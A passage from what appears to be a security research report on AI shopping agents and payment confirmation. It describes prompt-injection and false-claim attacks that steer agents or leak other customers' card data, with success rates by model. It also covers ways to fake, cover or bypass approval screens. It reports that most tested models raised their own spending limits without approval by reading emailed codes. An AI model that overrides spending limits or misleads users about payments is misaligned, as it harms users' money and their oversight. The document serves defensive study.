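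Vault Whisper and Branded Whisper use planted instructions. Selection Whisper contains no instruction, and is the steered choice from the coffee grinder example.

| Attack | Model | Success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45 of 50 (90%) | 79–96% |
| Branded Whisper | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28 of 50 (56%) | 42–69% |
| Selection Whisper | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 66 of 90 (73%) | 63–81% |

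Selection Whisper succeeded only 23 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the sample agents' documented default. Upgrading to that model's successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, made the attack more effective.

The rates for Vault Whisper and Branded Whisper come from the last of three rounds of rewording. Vault Whisper's rate rose from 32 to 60 to 90 percent, and Branded Whisper's from 14 to 34 to 56 percent. The final rates therefore reflect an attacker who has practised against an undefended agent, which a determined merchant could also do.

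A confirmation screen can't prevent the Vault Whisper leak, because the agent requests another customer's data before any cart exists. Google accepted the report of it as a moderate-severity bug.

### Why a false fact works better than an order

Selection Whisper worked to some degree on all 17 Google models in the study, but results varied widely:

| Model | Rate of steered recommendations |
|---|---|
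| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.2% |

Google's larger Pro models were no safer than its small ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro at first appeared to resist every attack because a length limit had cut off its answers before they named a product. Claude Opus 5 treated the merchant's statement as a claim to verify. It declined to recommend the unfamiliar premium brand, asked the merchant about availability, or suggested a third product.

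Louck and colleagues conclude that a buyer can't specify or purchase resistance, because price and vendor don't predict it. Part of their evidence is weak. In their example of two equally priced models with different outcomes, the models leaked another customer's data in 95 and 85 percent of 20 trials each. Their comparison of two Google models is stronger, because an open model leaked in 5 percent of trials and a Flash-Lite model in 95 percent. But an agent company can test models before choosing one, and in this study that would have removed most of the steering. The conclusion applies better to AP2's maintainers, because they don't choose the models other companies run.

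A separate comparison suggests why training against prompt injection isn't enough. Anthropic's recent Opus models followed an instruction to promote a product in 3 to 4 percent of 90 scenarios. Promotions presented as fact succeeded in 72 percent of trials across 27 models from six organisations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the instruction in 7 of 90 scenarios and accepted the false claim in 9 of 32. The scenarios differed, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A plausible explanation is that a model can learn to ignore instructions from a web page, but a shopping agent has to rely on some of what shops say about their products.

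The attack doesn't depend on AP2. In two unrelated agent systems, the false sentence led the agent to choose the more expensive product in 30 of 30 and 29 of 30 trials, and neither agent chose that product in 30 trials without the sentence.

### The same sentence, pasted and fetched

Louck and colleagues also tried the attack on Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted the strongest sentence into the chat, the assistant rejected it and recommended the cheaper product in all eight trials. But when they put the sentence on an ordinary web page and had the assistant fetch the page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials.

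Three other sentences, which gave different reasons for preferring the more expensive product, changed the recommendation in 7, 11 and 12 of 12 trials. The recommendation never changed when the page showed the same two products without a false claim. Before each trial, the researchers checked that the assistant had read the page, so that a failed download wouldn't be counted as a refusal.

A more expensive version of the assistant did little better, following the claim in 11 of 13 trials. In one refusal, it identified the page as a prompt injection test, but it usually accepted the same page. The samples are too small for precise rates, but they show that a company can't test a shopping agent by typing attacks into the chat, because a real merchant's text comes from a page.

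### Comparing the cart with a saved listing

Louck and colleagues built a defence called A-VIP. To counter Vault Whisper, it stops the agent from naming a customer when contacting the wallet. The agent instead receives a single-use token tied to the current login, so it cannot ask for another customer's cards.

Against corrupted carts, A-VIP saves a copy of each product, price and currency when the agent displays the listing. It later accepts the signed cart only if:

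1. each line matches a product and price in the saved copy;
2. the quantity is no higher than the user requested;
3. the currency is one that the listing showed;
4. the total equals the sum of the lines.

A-VIP also rejects any payee other than the merchant that displayed the product. On a marketplace, this ties the payment to the storefront where the agent found the item, but the check can't detect a look-alike storefront.

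For the grinder, the comparison would reject a bean subscription that wasn't in the listing. This check can catch hidden items that a spending limit misses. The researchers took attacks that had succeeded and applied the limits from AP2's other sample agent, which buys while the user is away. A list of permitted payees stopped all 634 redirected payments, and a price ceiling stopped all 534 inflated prices. But all 597 unrequested extras passed the ceiling because they left the total unchanged.

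Separate lines for tax, delivery and discounts are acceptable if the listing showed them or the user authorised them. Louck and colleagues report no false alarms from these comparisons, but that result follows largely from the rules themselves. The only measured count they give for the cart checks is 68 carts from their own experiments. Live shops would be a harder test because a price can change between the listing and the checkout.

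The design also assumes that an honest agent saves the listing. A hijacked agent that saves the listing can add the beans to the copy too, so ordinary code should store the merchant's reply before the model reads it.

A-VIP's comparison accepted all 68 carts from successful Selection Whisper attacks on two models. Each cart contained a real product at its displayed price, in the right quantity and from the right seller. The attack had changed which product the agent chose, and the saved listing doesn't record which one the agent should have chosen. If a listing makes a false claim, an exact copy of it will also contain that claim.

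### Asking whenever a cheaper match exists

For these carts, A-VIP falls back on the price. It finds the cheapest product in the catalogue that meets the user's stated requirements and asks for confirmation if the cart contains a more expensive one. If the user has stated a budget, it treats that as permission to spend up to the limit and doesn't ask.

| Carts | Number that led to a prompt |
|---|---|
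| Steered by Selection Whisper | 68 of 68 |
| Legitimate premium purchase, no budget stated | 16 of 16 |
| Legitimate premium purchase, budget stated | 0 of 8 |

The 68 prompts aren't a surprise, because every promoted product cost more than the cheapest match. A seller would cause no prompt if it promoted a worse product at the same price, or if it sold the grinder and an accessory as a single product.

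The 16 unnecessary prompts are a drawback of the rule. When no budget is set, it interrupts everyone who deliberately buys anything but the cheapest match, and people who see constant prompts may stop reading them.

Louck and colleagues argue that stating a budget removes these interruptions without reducing protection, which seems too optimistic. Suppose the user says "up to $150" and a false claim moves the agent from the $80 grinder to the $120 one. The purchase is within budget, so the rule as described wouldn't trigger a confirmation. The budget limits the user's loss but doesn't reveal that the choice was steered. Louck and colleagues write elsewhere that a generous budget would still lead to a confirmation, which is hard to reconcile with the 0 of 8.

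Applying the rule also requires determining which products count as matches, and a requirement such as "quiet" is as hard for ordinary code to check here as in an open mandate.

### What else the screen could show

If the prompt shows only "Approve $120?", the user has little reason to suspect the claim about the $80 model.

The screen could show the user's original request in their own words, "the $80 grinder", directly above the $120 cart. This needs no help from the merchant and makes an unrequested bean subscription easier to notice. It helps less with a vague request such as "a good grinder", because both grinders satisfy it.

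Ordinary code could add the cheaper alternative to the confirmation screen, as in "Also listed: the $80 model, in stock", using the catalogue's price and stock fields instead of its description. If the agent had been steered away from that model, the user would see the agent's reason alongside the stock record that contradicts it. A merchant that controls both the description and the stock record could falsify both, or remove the $80 model. On a marketplace, the check is stronger when one seller makes a claim about another seller's product, because the software can look at the other seller's listing.

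A-VIP can't establish whether a displayed price was fair, because AP2's signed records don't contain that information. Price-tracking services already keep independent price histories for some large shops. These could show that the $120 model usually costs $90, or that other shops still sell the $80 model. But the tracker has to match the exact product, and its operator learns what the user is considering. An operator that earns commission on sales may also have reasons to favour a shop.

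For the grinder, the request and the cheaper alternative are probably enough, and both fit in a few lines. The screen should also attribute any explanation it displays, as in "The seller says the $80 model is discontinued." Without the attribution, the seller's claim looks like a fact that the wallet or bank has checked.

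## When a trusted screen can be imitated, covered or operated by the agent

A confirmation screen that labels the seller's claims correctly can still fail if the user is looking at a copy of it, another window hides it, or the agent presses the button. A trusted screen must therefore be one that the user can recognise, that no other software can draw over, and that only the user can answer.

### Recognising the real payment screen

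A web page can show anything inside its own area of the browser, including a picture of a payment sheet or of a whole browser window with the right address at the top. For this reason, *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to guarantee human approval of an agent's actions, treats an ordinary browser tab as untrusted. It also treats text messages and emails as untrusted, because their senders are easy to fake.

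An imitation screen can't approve a payment by itself, since it can't produce the wallet's or the bank's signature. But the user may type a card number into it, or may assume that its description, "Coffee grinder, $80", applies to a real but less detailed prompt that appears a moment later.

To help customers spot forged login pages, Bank of America, ING Direct and other banks once had them choose an image, which the bank then displayed above the password box. A forged page wouldn't have the image, so the banks told customers not to log in without it. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, tested whether people followed that advice.

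Researchers recruited 67 customers of one bank to do routine online banking. Nineteen played a fictional customer, 20 played the same customer with a note that he cared about security, and 28 used their own accounts. Over three logins, they saw increasingly obvious signs of a forged page. First, the browser's signs of an encrypted connection disappeared. Then the bank's authentication image was replaced by a notice saying that the bank was upgrading the feature. Finally, a full-page browser warning advised them to leave.

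| Sign of a forged page | Entered the password, all groups | Entered the password, own accounts |
|---|---|---|
| No signs of encryption | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| Image missing | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
| Full-page warning | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

The totals shrink because the researchers dropped participants whose responses they couldn't confirm. Everyone saw the signs in the same order, so the table can't show how well each would work alone. The sample was also small, and 91 percent of participants were students. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 23 of 25 runs from about 74 to 99 percent. In a larger online experiment, *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images*, 73 percent of 482 participants entered their password on a simulated bank site after the image and its caption had been removed. The exact share is uncertain, but most participants in both experiments continued.

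People are evidently bad at noticing that something is missing, at least when the page contains an excuse for it. A hijacked agent could make an excuse too, for instance by writing in the chat that the wallet has a new design. Safer designs don't depend on the user spotting a fake. A passkey won't sign for a look-alike domain, even if the user believes it is real. A user who opens the bank's app from the phone's home screen, instead of following a link from the agent, also avoids most imitations. Neither measure guarantees that the user reads the real screen, since a fake window can still show a false explanation of a real prompt.

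### Keeping other windows off the screen

An attacker can also cover the real screen, for example by placing a decoy over an AP2 consent screen. If the user taps the decoy and the tap lands on the real button underneath, researchers call the attack tapjacking on phones and clickjacking on the web.

Beer, Squarcina and colleagues (2025) showed in *TapTrap* that a malicious app could misuse Android's animations between screens so that what users saw didn't match what they were tapping. The app needed no special permissions. The usual defence on Android, which is to block or detect windows that other apps draw on top, didn't stop it because the attack used no such window. The attack worked on Android 15 and could also affect web pages.

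Beer and colleagues analysed 99,705 apps from Google's Play Store and found no sign that anyone was using the attack, but 76.3 percent of the apps were vulnerable to it. In a test with 20 people, every participant missed at least one variant. This rules out vigilance as a defence, though it doesn't show how often a shopper would be fooled.

Chrome, Firefox and GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, had fixed the vulnerability by July 2025, according to TU Wien Informatics. Android's own fix seems to have come in December. Google's *Android Security Bulletin* (2025) lists two high-severity flaws in Android 13 to 16 that match the problem. MITRE's *CVE-2025-48639* describes a tapjacking flaw in the code for screen transitions that could lead people to grant permissions unknowingly, and MITRE's *CVE-2025-48621* attributes the other flaw to an insecure default in the same code. Phones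 with the December 2025 security update or later have both fixes, but phones that no longer receive updates probably don't.

A payment app can add its own protection. Breckenridge and colleagues built a prototype approval app called Countersign, which blocks overlays on Android and checks at the moment of approval that its window is in front and uncovered. This is unnecessary on iPhones because iOS doesn't let one app draw over another. Countersign also asks for a fingerprint or face scan, so a misdirected tap can't approve anything. It still relies on the operating system to keep other apps away from its screen, so Breckenridge and colleagues would like to see Android Protected Confirmation return, with an equivalent on iPhones.

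Browser extensions are a more likely problem here than TapTrap, because TapTrap needs a malicious app on the user's phone and hijacking a shopping agent doesn't put one there. An agent that runs as an extension can often change the pages it works on, so it could cover a confirmation panel that is part of a page. It normally can't draw over the browser's own dialogs, which is a good reason to put the confirmation in one.

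### Letting only the user answer

An agent in the user's browser often acts as the user. In a Microsoft presentation, *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, Huang (2025) assumes that such agents can inherit the user's identity from the browser, hold payment information and see what is happening on several sites. If the shop asks "Place this order?" on a page, the agent's click looks like the user's.

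An agent can make an unwanted purchase without being hijacked. In Huang's example, a shop offers agents a function called `finalizeCart`, which could mean either reviewing the cart or paying for it. An agent that guesses wrong buys the grinder in the cart when the user only wanted to see the total.

Many services ask the user to confirm an action with a one-time code, but a correct code shows only that a person or an agent could read the message containing it. Circle, a cryptocurrency company, offers wallets that let an agent spend within limits, and it confirms any change to those limits with an emailed code. Breckenridge and colleagues found that nine of ten leading models, when they could read the user's email, raised their own spending limit without approval at least once, with no attacker involved. Circle now tells users to enter the code themselves and never to give an agent unrestricted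 access to their email.

Having users enter the code themselves doesn't remove every risk. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) points out that an agent can relay a plain code to a different action. Dynamic linking limits this to payments with the same amount and payee.

An agent can also bypass a good approval method if a weaker one is available. Breckenridge and colleagues note that approval apps often fall back to text messages or restore themselves from a backup. If the bank's app offers to "send a code instead", an agent that can read the user's messages can choose that option. Registration needs protection from the agent too. Kodathala and colleagues proved the main properties of their approval system assuming that only the user can register the first passkey. Otherwise, the agent can register one and approve its own actions. A bank therefore shouldn't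 let somebody add a new phone with only an emailed code.

Breckenridge and colleagues also proved a more general result. If the agent controls the computer through which the user reaches a service, and the user has no other trusted device or channel, the service cannot tell the agent from the user. The agent can read everything the user receives and send anything the user could send, so no wording or extra question on that computer can fix the problem.

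The user needs something outside the agent's reach, and it must work in at least one of two ways:

- *It accepts an answer that the agent can't fake.* A button or fingerprint sensor conveys only "yes", so the device must also have a display that the agent can't alter or imitate. A security key with no screen fails this test, because the user can't see which purchase the touch will approve.
- *It shows the user a secret that the agent can't read.* The user enters the secret on the computer to approve one particular purchase.

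In both cases, the service also needs evidence that it is dealing with the real device, not software the agent controls. Phones and some hardware wallets can provide this evidence through a certificate from the manufacturer or operating-system maker.

On a phone, the fingerprint seems better than the secret because other apps can sometimes see the screen, for instance through the accessibility services that phone agents use. The Hacker News' *Pixnapping Android Flaw* (2025) describes a flaw that let one Android app work out what another was displaying. Google issued a patch in September 2025, but a workaround was then found.

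Some users will want the agent to answer confirmation requests for them and will give it whatever it needs to do so. Breckenridge and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, which only a key that the user can't copy will prevent. For an $80 grinder, letting the agent answer may be the user's own business. But a bank that uses the approval as evidence in a dispute has a reason to care whether the user or the agent gave it.

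### Two apps on one phone

Banks used to rely on the phone being separate from the computer. Malware on the computer could tamper with a payment but couldn't read the code that the bank sent to the phone. In 2016, Konoth and van der Veen showed with practical attacks on Android and iOS that synchronisation was removing this separation. Once a phone and a computer share apps and messages, an attacker in the computer's browser may be able to get the phone's codes. A shopping agent on a laptop that displays the user's text messages may also be able to read the codes, without any malware.

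German banks had meanwhile begun to replace paper codes and card readers with apps. In *AppTAN (In)Security*, Haupert and Müller examined an app from the country's savings banks that let customers make and confirm a transfer on the same phone. Their *On App-based Matrix Code Authentication in Online Banking* (2018) then compared three arrangements: approval on a second device, approval in a second app on the same phone, and approval inside the banking app itself.

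They demonstrated the difference on apps from Deutsche Bank, Commerzbank and Norisbank. On a phone that malware fully controlled, the customer entered a transfer in the banking app and saw the same details in the approval app, but the bank received and carried out a different transfer. The second app added no protection because the malware had changed what both apps displayed. The attack didn't work against Comdirect, which required a second device.

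A hijacked shopping agent doesn't have that much control over a phone. Also, only 13 percent of German online banking customers used single-phone approval at the time.

According to Haupert and Müller, a draft of the European technical rules for PSD2 called for independent or segregated channels for making and confirming a payment. The final draft dropped this requirement and allowed one phone to do both, as long as the software ran in separated secure environments.

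Banks and their suppliers have since concentrated on making the apps harder to tamper with. OneSpan's *Mitigating Transaction Manipulation Attacks against App-based Authentication Schemes* recommends software that protects an app while it runs, but says that only a separate hardware device stops the attack completely. OneSpan sells authentication products, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, though Haupert and Müller also considered dedicated devices excellent. cnlab (2025) rates banking with two devices as highly secure against malware. It rates banking on one phone as moderately secure, because malware is rarer on phones but there is no independent second factor. The consumer advice centre Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg tells people that these methods are really safer only with two devices.

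Kodathala and colleagues tried to measure what a second device adds for agents. They showed simulated approvers the same trusted description of an action either on a phone or on the agent's own computer. The results matched in 137 of 140 comparisons, and an unrelated feature explained the other three. But the experiments compromised only the agent, not the computer's display, so the two devices were bound to perform alike. A second device protects against losing control of the first. As long as the agent can't reach the first device's prompt, a second device may not be worth the trouble for an $80 purchase.

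### What each kind of agent can reach

A remote agent runs a browser on a company's server. An agent in the user's browser works with the user's own tabs and logins. An agent with full device control can see the screen and click or type in any app. The table shows which screens remain independent of each type of agent, assuming the operating system has not been compromised.

| Confirmation surface | Remote agent | Agent in the user's browser | Agent with full device control |
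|---|---|---|---|
| Chat panel on a web page | Independent | Only if the platform keeps the agent out of that page | Not independent |
| Code by email or text | Independent unless the agent can read the messages | Not independent if the browser can open the messages | Not independent if the messages reach that device |
| Browser prompt with a fingerprint | Independent if it opens on the user's device, which SPC can't yet arrange | Independent if the agent can act only inside pages | The agent can't supply the fingerprint |
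| Wallet or bank's app on the same device | Independent | Independent | Only if approval needs a fingerprint, face scan or physical button |
| Bank's app on a second device | Independent | Independent | Independent if the agent can't control that device too |
| Hardware device with its own screen | Independent | Independent | Independent |

When an agent has full control of a device, the fingerprint check matters most, because accessibility services let the agent tap and type in other apps but not operate the fingerprint sensor. If the prompt accepts a PIN instead, an agent that knows the PIN may be able to enter it. The agent can also choose when to open the real prompt, such as just after the user has agreed to something else.

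An agent's maker can limit which apps the agent can operate. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent can operate the user's desktop, but it can only view browsers and trading platforms, not click in them. It could therefore read a payment page but not press the pay button. The agent can operate most other apps, so the protection depends on putting each payment app in the right category. The handbook also warns against using browser automation for financial transfers unless a human can confirm them independently.

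If a shopping agent controls the user's phone, the user could confirm purchases independently on a second phone or a card reader. The second phone would no longer be separate if the user installed the same agent on it or forwarded its messages to the first phone.

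## Whether people notice a wrong purchase on the screen

A shopping agent can't control a bank's app on a separate phone, but the user still has to read what the app shows. If the app shows $95 for an $80 grinder and the user approves anyway, the separate phone hasn't prevented the overcharge. Researchers have studied this kind of mistake since at least 2008, first with bank transfers and later with cryptocurrency wallets and AI agents.

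### Altered bank transfers

*An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) studied a check that many banks used at the time. The customer enters a transfer on the bank's website, and the bank texts back the amount, the account number and a code. If malware on the computer has changed the account number, the text shows the changed number, because that is what the bank received. A careful customer compares the text with the intended transfer and enters the code only if the two match.

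The researchers built a simulated bank and altered some of the transfers. Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang (2010), in *Display Security for Online Transactions*, give the results for two kinds of change:

| Change to the account number | Approved | Noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious: half of the digits | 21% | 79% |
| Subtle: one digit out of eight | 61% | 39% |

(A university press release, innovations-report's *Human error puts online banking security at risk*, defines the obvious change as five or more digits.)

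The result for the obvious change is more relevant to bank fraud, since a thief can rarely get an account number one digit away from the right one. But a seller can choose a name one letter away from a familiar one, so the 61 percent figure may be more relevant to a swapped payee, although a name means more to a shopper than a string of digits.

Kiljan (2017) reports in *Exploring, Expanding and Evaluating Usable Security in Online Banking* that the 2008 experiment had 92 participants, with an average of 7.4 transfers each. Kiljan also repeated the subtle attack with ten students, who entered transfers on a simulated bank's website and then compared them with the details in an email. Their instructions were to compare carefully and reject any transfer that differed, with no mention of a possible attack. The students approved 10 of 33 altered transfers, or 30 percent, and six of the ten approved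 at least one. They never rejected a correct transfer.

The timings suggest that most of these mistakes didn't come from skipping the check. The fastest student to catch a changed digit took 51 seconds. Two of the ten wrong approvals took only 14 and 22 seconds, but the other eight took at least 46, so those students probably looked at the number and failed to see the difference. (Some may have been doing something else for part of that time.)

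Catching one attack seemed to help students catch others. Three of the four students who caught every altered transfer had faced an attack on their first attempt, while five of the six who missed at least one had started with a correct transfer. Ten people are too few to establish this, but the pattern is worrying for shopping, where a user might approve hundreds of correct purchases before seeing a wrong one. About half of the transfers in Kiljan's test were altered, which probably made the students more alert than shoppers would be.

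Some people decide that the check isn't worth the effort. In another part of Kiljan's work, seven experts rated ways to approve bank transfers. One of them, who used the text-message method in daily life, admitted skipping the comparison because the risk seemed low.

### Checking only part of the screen

Owners of hardware wallets have a harder comparison to make, because an Ethereum address has 40 characters after its prefix. *EthClipper* (2021), a paper on attacks against these wallets, observes that users tend to check only the first or last few characters, or none. An attacker can therefore generate addresses until one has the same first and last few characters as the intended address. The device then displays the attacker's address accurately, but the user mistakes it for the intended one.

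People also check only some of the fields. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) surveyed 50 cryptocurrency wallet users, most of them experienced. Before signing, 78 percent said they checked the amount and 71 percent the recipient's address, but few said they checked the expiry time. These figures are self-reported, so the true shares may be lower.

Subscription terms are like the expiry time in this respect, because they matter later and the user doesn't need them to recognise the purchase. This is another reason to show the monthly charge beside the total, where people already look.

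### What people let an agent buy

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on agents. The experiment had 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, including emails, an airport trip and some purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond anything the user had requested. Two of these were purchases: $12 of travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass.

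One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and the user approved or refused the other ten. The third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, including spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. Every prompt accurately described the action in plain language and included the amount.

| Unrequested purchase | Asked about everything | Asked when the model chose to | Asked under the user's own rule |
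|---|---|---|---|
| $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 approved (35%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| $25 lounge pass | 11 of 34 approved (32%) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |

Across the three groups, participants approved 100 of the 218 prompts for these purchases, but approving a purchase doesn't mean they failed to notice it. Some may have read "$12 travel insurance", thought it sensible and accepted it, particularly since no real money was at stake. In the coffee grinder example, a user might also see the bean subscription and assume it belongs with the grinder.

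But people also approved things they had said they didn't want. Before the simulated day began, participants said whether an assistant should take particular actions. The third group then received 56 prompts for unrequested actions, not all of them purchases, that the participant had said the assistant should never take. Participants approved 24 of them. An agent's prompt may therefore be a poor record of what the user wanted, even when it accurately records what the user accepted.

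The group that saw all 18 prompts refused more unrequested actions than either group that saw fewer, which doesn't fit the simple idea that more prompts mean less attention. In the second group, seven of the ten prompts were for unrequested actions, and participants still approved 46 percent of those. However, the session took about 11 minutes, which is short for testing fatigue, and the groups differed in more than the number of prompts. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

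Other studies have found that people's confidence is a poor guide to how well they have checked. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. Many missed the defects but were highly confident, and they ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem. Similarly, a shopper might check that a grinder is in the cart without looking at what else is there.

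In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 people looked for errors made by computer-using agents. A redesigned record of the agent's steps helped them find errors 0.65 standard deviations faster. But when they missed an error, they reported being more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. Both figures are rough because the study had so few participants. Still, a clearer screen can have a drawback if it convinces users that they would have noticed any problem.

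### Habituation to repeated prompts

Makers of coding agents have much more data on approvals than makers of shopping agents do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

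Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Those commands may all have been fine, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

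Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most of the prompts with an automated check, so it had a reason to emphasise the weakness of human review. The testers also worked in a prepared environment, where none of their own work was at risk. Part of the decline may have occurred because people who approve everything quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts. Even so, the sample is large and the detection rate is very low.

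The 13.6 percent figure shouldn't be applied directly to purchases. Shoppers may notice errors more easily because most people approve far fewer purchases than a programmer approves commands, a price is easier to read than a command, and shoppers are spending their own money. But a wrong purchase may also be harder to spot, since the test used a clearly dangerous command, while an unwanted bag of coffee beans looks normal in a cart with a grinder.

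The effect of repetition probably carries over, especially if the agent asks about minor steps as well as payments. If an agent requests permission to open a shop's page, accept cookies, fill in an address and choose a delivery slot, the user will have pressed "Allow" four times, and begun to do it by habit, before the payment prompt appears. Using a different screen and gesture for the payment would help distinguish it from the other requests.

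Anthropic also found that users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a task. Many of these users presumably just changed their minds, so the figure doesn't measure how often people catch errors. But it suggests that people do engage when they are asked less often and about the whole task. Confirming the finished cart once is more like reviewing a plan than answering a permission prompt, which is a reason to prefer it to a series of small approvals.

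If prompts are too frequent, users will also turn them off. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

### When the user already believes a false story

In the experiments so far, nobody gave the participants a reason to expect the wrong details. Fraudsters routinely give their victims one. IBM described an attack on bank customers whose computers were infected with malware. After a customer logged in, the malware changed the bank's page to announce an upgraded security system and invite the customer to take part in training. For the training, the customer was to make a transfer to a supposedly fictitious account and confirm it with the code that the bank sent to their phone. The page promised that no money would leave the customer's account, but the transfer was real.

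This customer could read every detail of the bank's message and still approve, because the message matched the story. The excuses that persuaded people to continue despite a missing security image or a bank's name check worked the same way.

A hijacked agent could do this more easily than a caller, because it is already in a conversation with the user and knows what the user is about to see. Suppose it has switched the grinder purchase to the look-alike seller, Brightway Ltd. Just before the bank's prompt appears, it writes, "Your bank will show the name Brightway Ltd. That's the company that owns Corner Coffee." The explanation is plausible because many shops trade under a name different from their legal one. When the user opens the bank's app and sees the name the agent predicted, the agent seems honest, even though the name should have raised suspicion.

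No experiment described here has tested this kind of excuse from an agent, so the size of the effect is uncertain. An agent may be less persuasive than a caller who claims to be from the bank's fraud department and keeps the victim on the line. But a user has normally asked the agent for help and has less reason to suspect it.

A mistaken agent can have the same effect without an attacker. If it misreads the beans as a free sample, it may tell the user that the extra $15 is tax.

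The confirmation screen can't correct a false explanation it has no record of, but its design can make some false explanations less believable. OWASP's *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet*, guidance from an organisation that promotes secure software, recommends using different methods for logging in and for approving a payment, because otherwise an attacker can present a payment as a login. In the grinder example, if the bank's app used a fingerprint for logins and a separate "Pay $95" step for payments, an agent that wrote "Please confirm it's you" would find it harder to pass off the payment as an identity check. OWASP accepts that such deception can still succeed, and advises developers not to make it easier.

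### Displays that improve detection

Qin and Duan have the best evidence that a better screen can change what people approve. They compared an ordinary cryptocurrency wallet screen with one that explained each request in plain language and labelled its risk as low, medium or high. Each participant saw one version and decided whether to sign six simulated requests. Four of them show the pattern:

| Request | Risk | Approved on the ordinary screen | Approved on the explained screen |
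|---|---|---|---|
| Create a digital collectible | Low | 58% | 92% |
| Move or exchange tokens | Medium | 73% | 51% |
| Grant an unlimited allowance | High | 37% | 10% |
| Phishing request | High | 33% | 18% |

People using the new screen also approved more of the safe requests, so it didn't just make them more cautious. Its effect on the medium-risk request is harder to judge. Some participants complained that a "medium" label came with no reason, and others found the screen crowded. People using the ordinary screen were about as confident in their decisions on the high-risk requests as on the safe ones.

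The exact percentages are uncertain because Qin and Duan report 128 participants, 64 for each screen, but the percentages and several of the statistical tests fit groups of 52 and 51. The risk labels were always right because the researchers had written the requests. In a shop, software would have to work out the risk, and a "low risk" label on a fraudulent purchase might do more harm than no label.

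Another approach is to have software make the comparison, which Alzomai and colleagues proposed in 2010 after seeing how often people missed changed digits. The customer would photograph the transfer on the computer's screen, and software on the phone would read the photograph and compare it with the bank's text message. In 60 attempts by 12 people, a phone of that time read the details correctly 49 times. The researchers didn't test whether customers would heed a warning that the details didn't match.

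Photographs are unnecessary for an agent's purchase if the trusted surface has saved the user's request and has the merchant's signed order. Ordinary code could put the two together and highlight only what differs:

- You asked for: one coffee grinder, $80
- Added: coffee beans, $15 a month

This gives the user one difference to judge instead of a full cart to search. It works for quantities, prices and extra lines, but not for vague requests. A highlighted difference also draws attention away from everything else, so it would be a mistake to highlight the $15 and leave an unfamiliar payee in small print.

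The third approach avoids the comparison by having the user enter the important values. In Kiljan's "What You Enter Is What You Sign" design, the customer types the amount and the account number into a separate device supplied by the bank. The device turns them into a signed code, and the bank reads the values from that code, so malware on the computer can't change them. Kiljan tested this with ten more students, who approved transfers much faster than the group that had to compare values. But the device didn't exist, and Kiljan assumed that the students' entries were secure, so the test didn't measure how well the method prevents fraud.

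Having the user enter the spending limit on the trusted surface, as suggested for open mandates, applies the same idea. The user could also choose the shop from a list of businesses they have paid before. For a cart with several items, the screen could leave them all unselected and ask the user to tap the ones to buy. A user who taps only the grinder would not buy the beans, even if they never noticed them in the cart.

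Having users enter a value themselves protects against a change to that value, but they can still be tricked into entering the wrong one. In the attack IBM described, customers entered the transfers themselves, using details from the fake training page. An agent could likewise falsely tell the user that the $80 grinder is discontinued and that they need to enter $120. The user should therefore set the limit before the agent starts shopping.

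Kiljan also suggested that banks run short training courses showing customers what an attack looks like, since people seemed to become more careful after spotting one. The idea is reasonable, and a shopping platform could occasionally insert a harmless wrong item and congratulate users who remove it. But the fraudsters IBM described disguised their attack as security training, so a real exercise should never involve approving a payment, and the platform should tell users this.

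### Evidence from agent purchases and from elsewhere

Only one of these results comes from purchases that an agent proposed:

| Claim about agent purchases | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People approve small purchases they didn't request, even when the prompt is accurate | Yan | Measured, in a simulation without real money |
| People miss a payee that differs slightly from the right one | AlZomai and colleagues, Kiljan | Inferred from account numbers in bank transfers |
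| People detect less after many prompts | Anthropic | Inferred from coding |
| Plain-language explanations reduce bad approvals | Qin and Duan | Inferred from cryptocurrency wallets |
| An agent's explanation can defeat an accurate screen | IBM | Inferred from fraud against bank customers |
| Highlighting differences from the original request improves detection | None | Untested |

Even Yan's result covers only part of the problem, because each unrequested purchase appeared in its own prompt. A bean subscription on the second line of a cart is easier to overlook. The results for the insurance and lounge pass also don't show whether people would notice swapped payees or steered choices.

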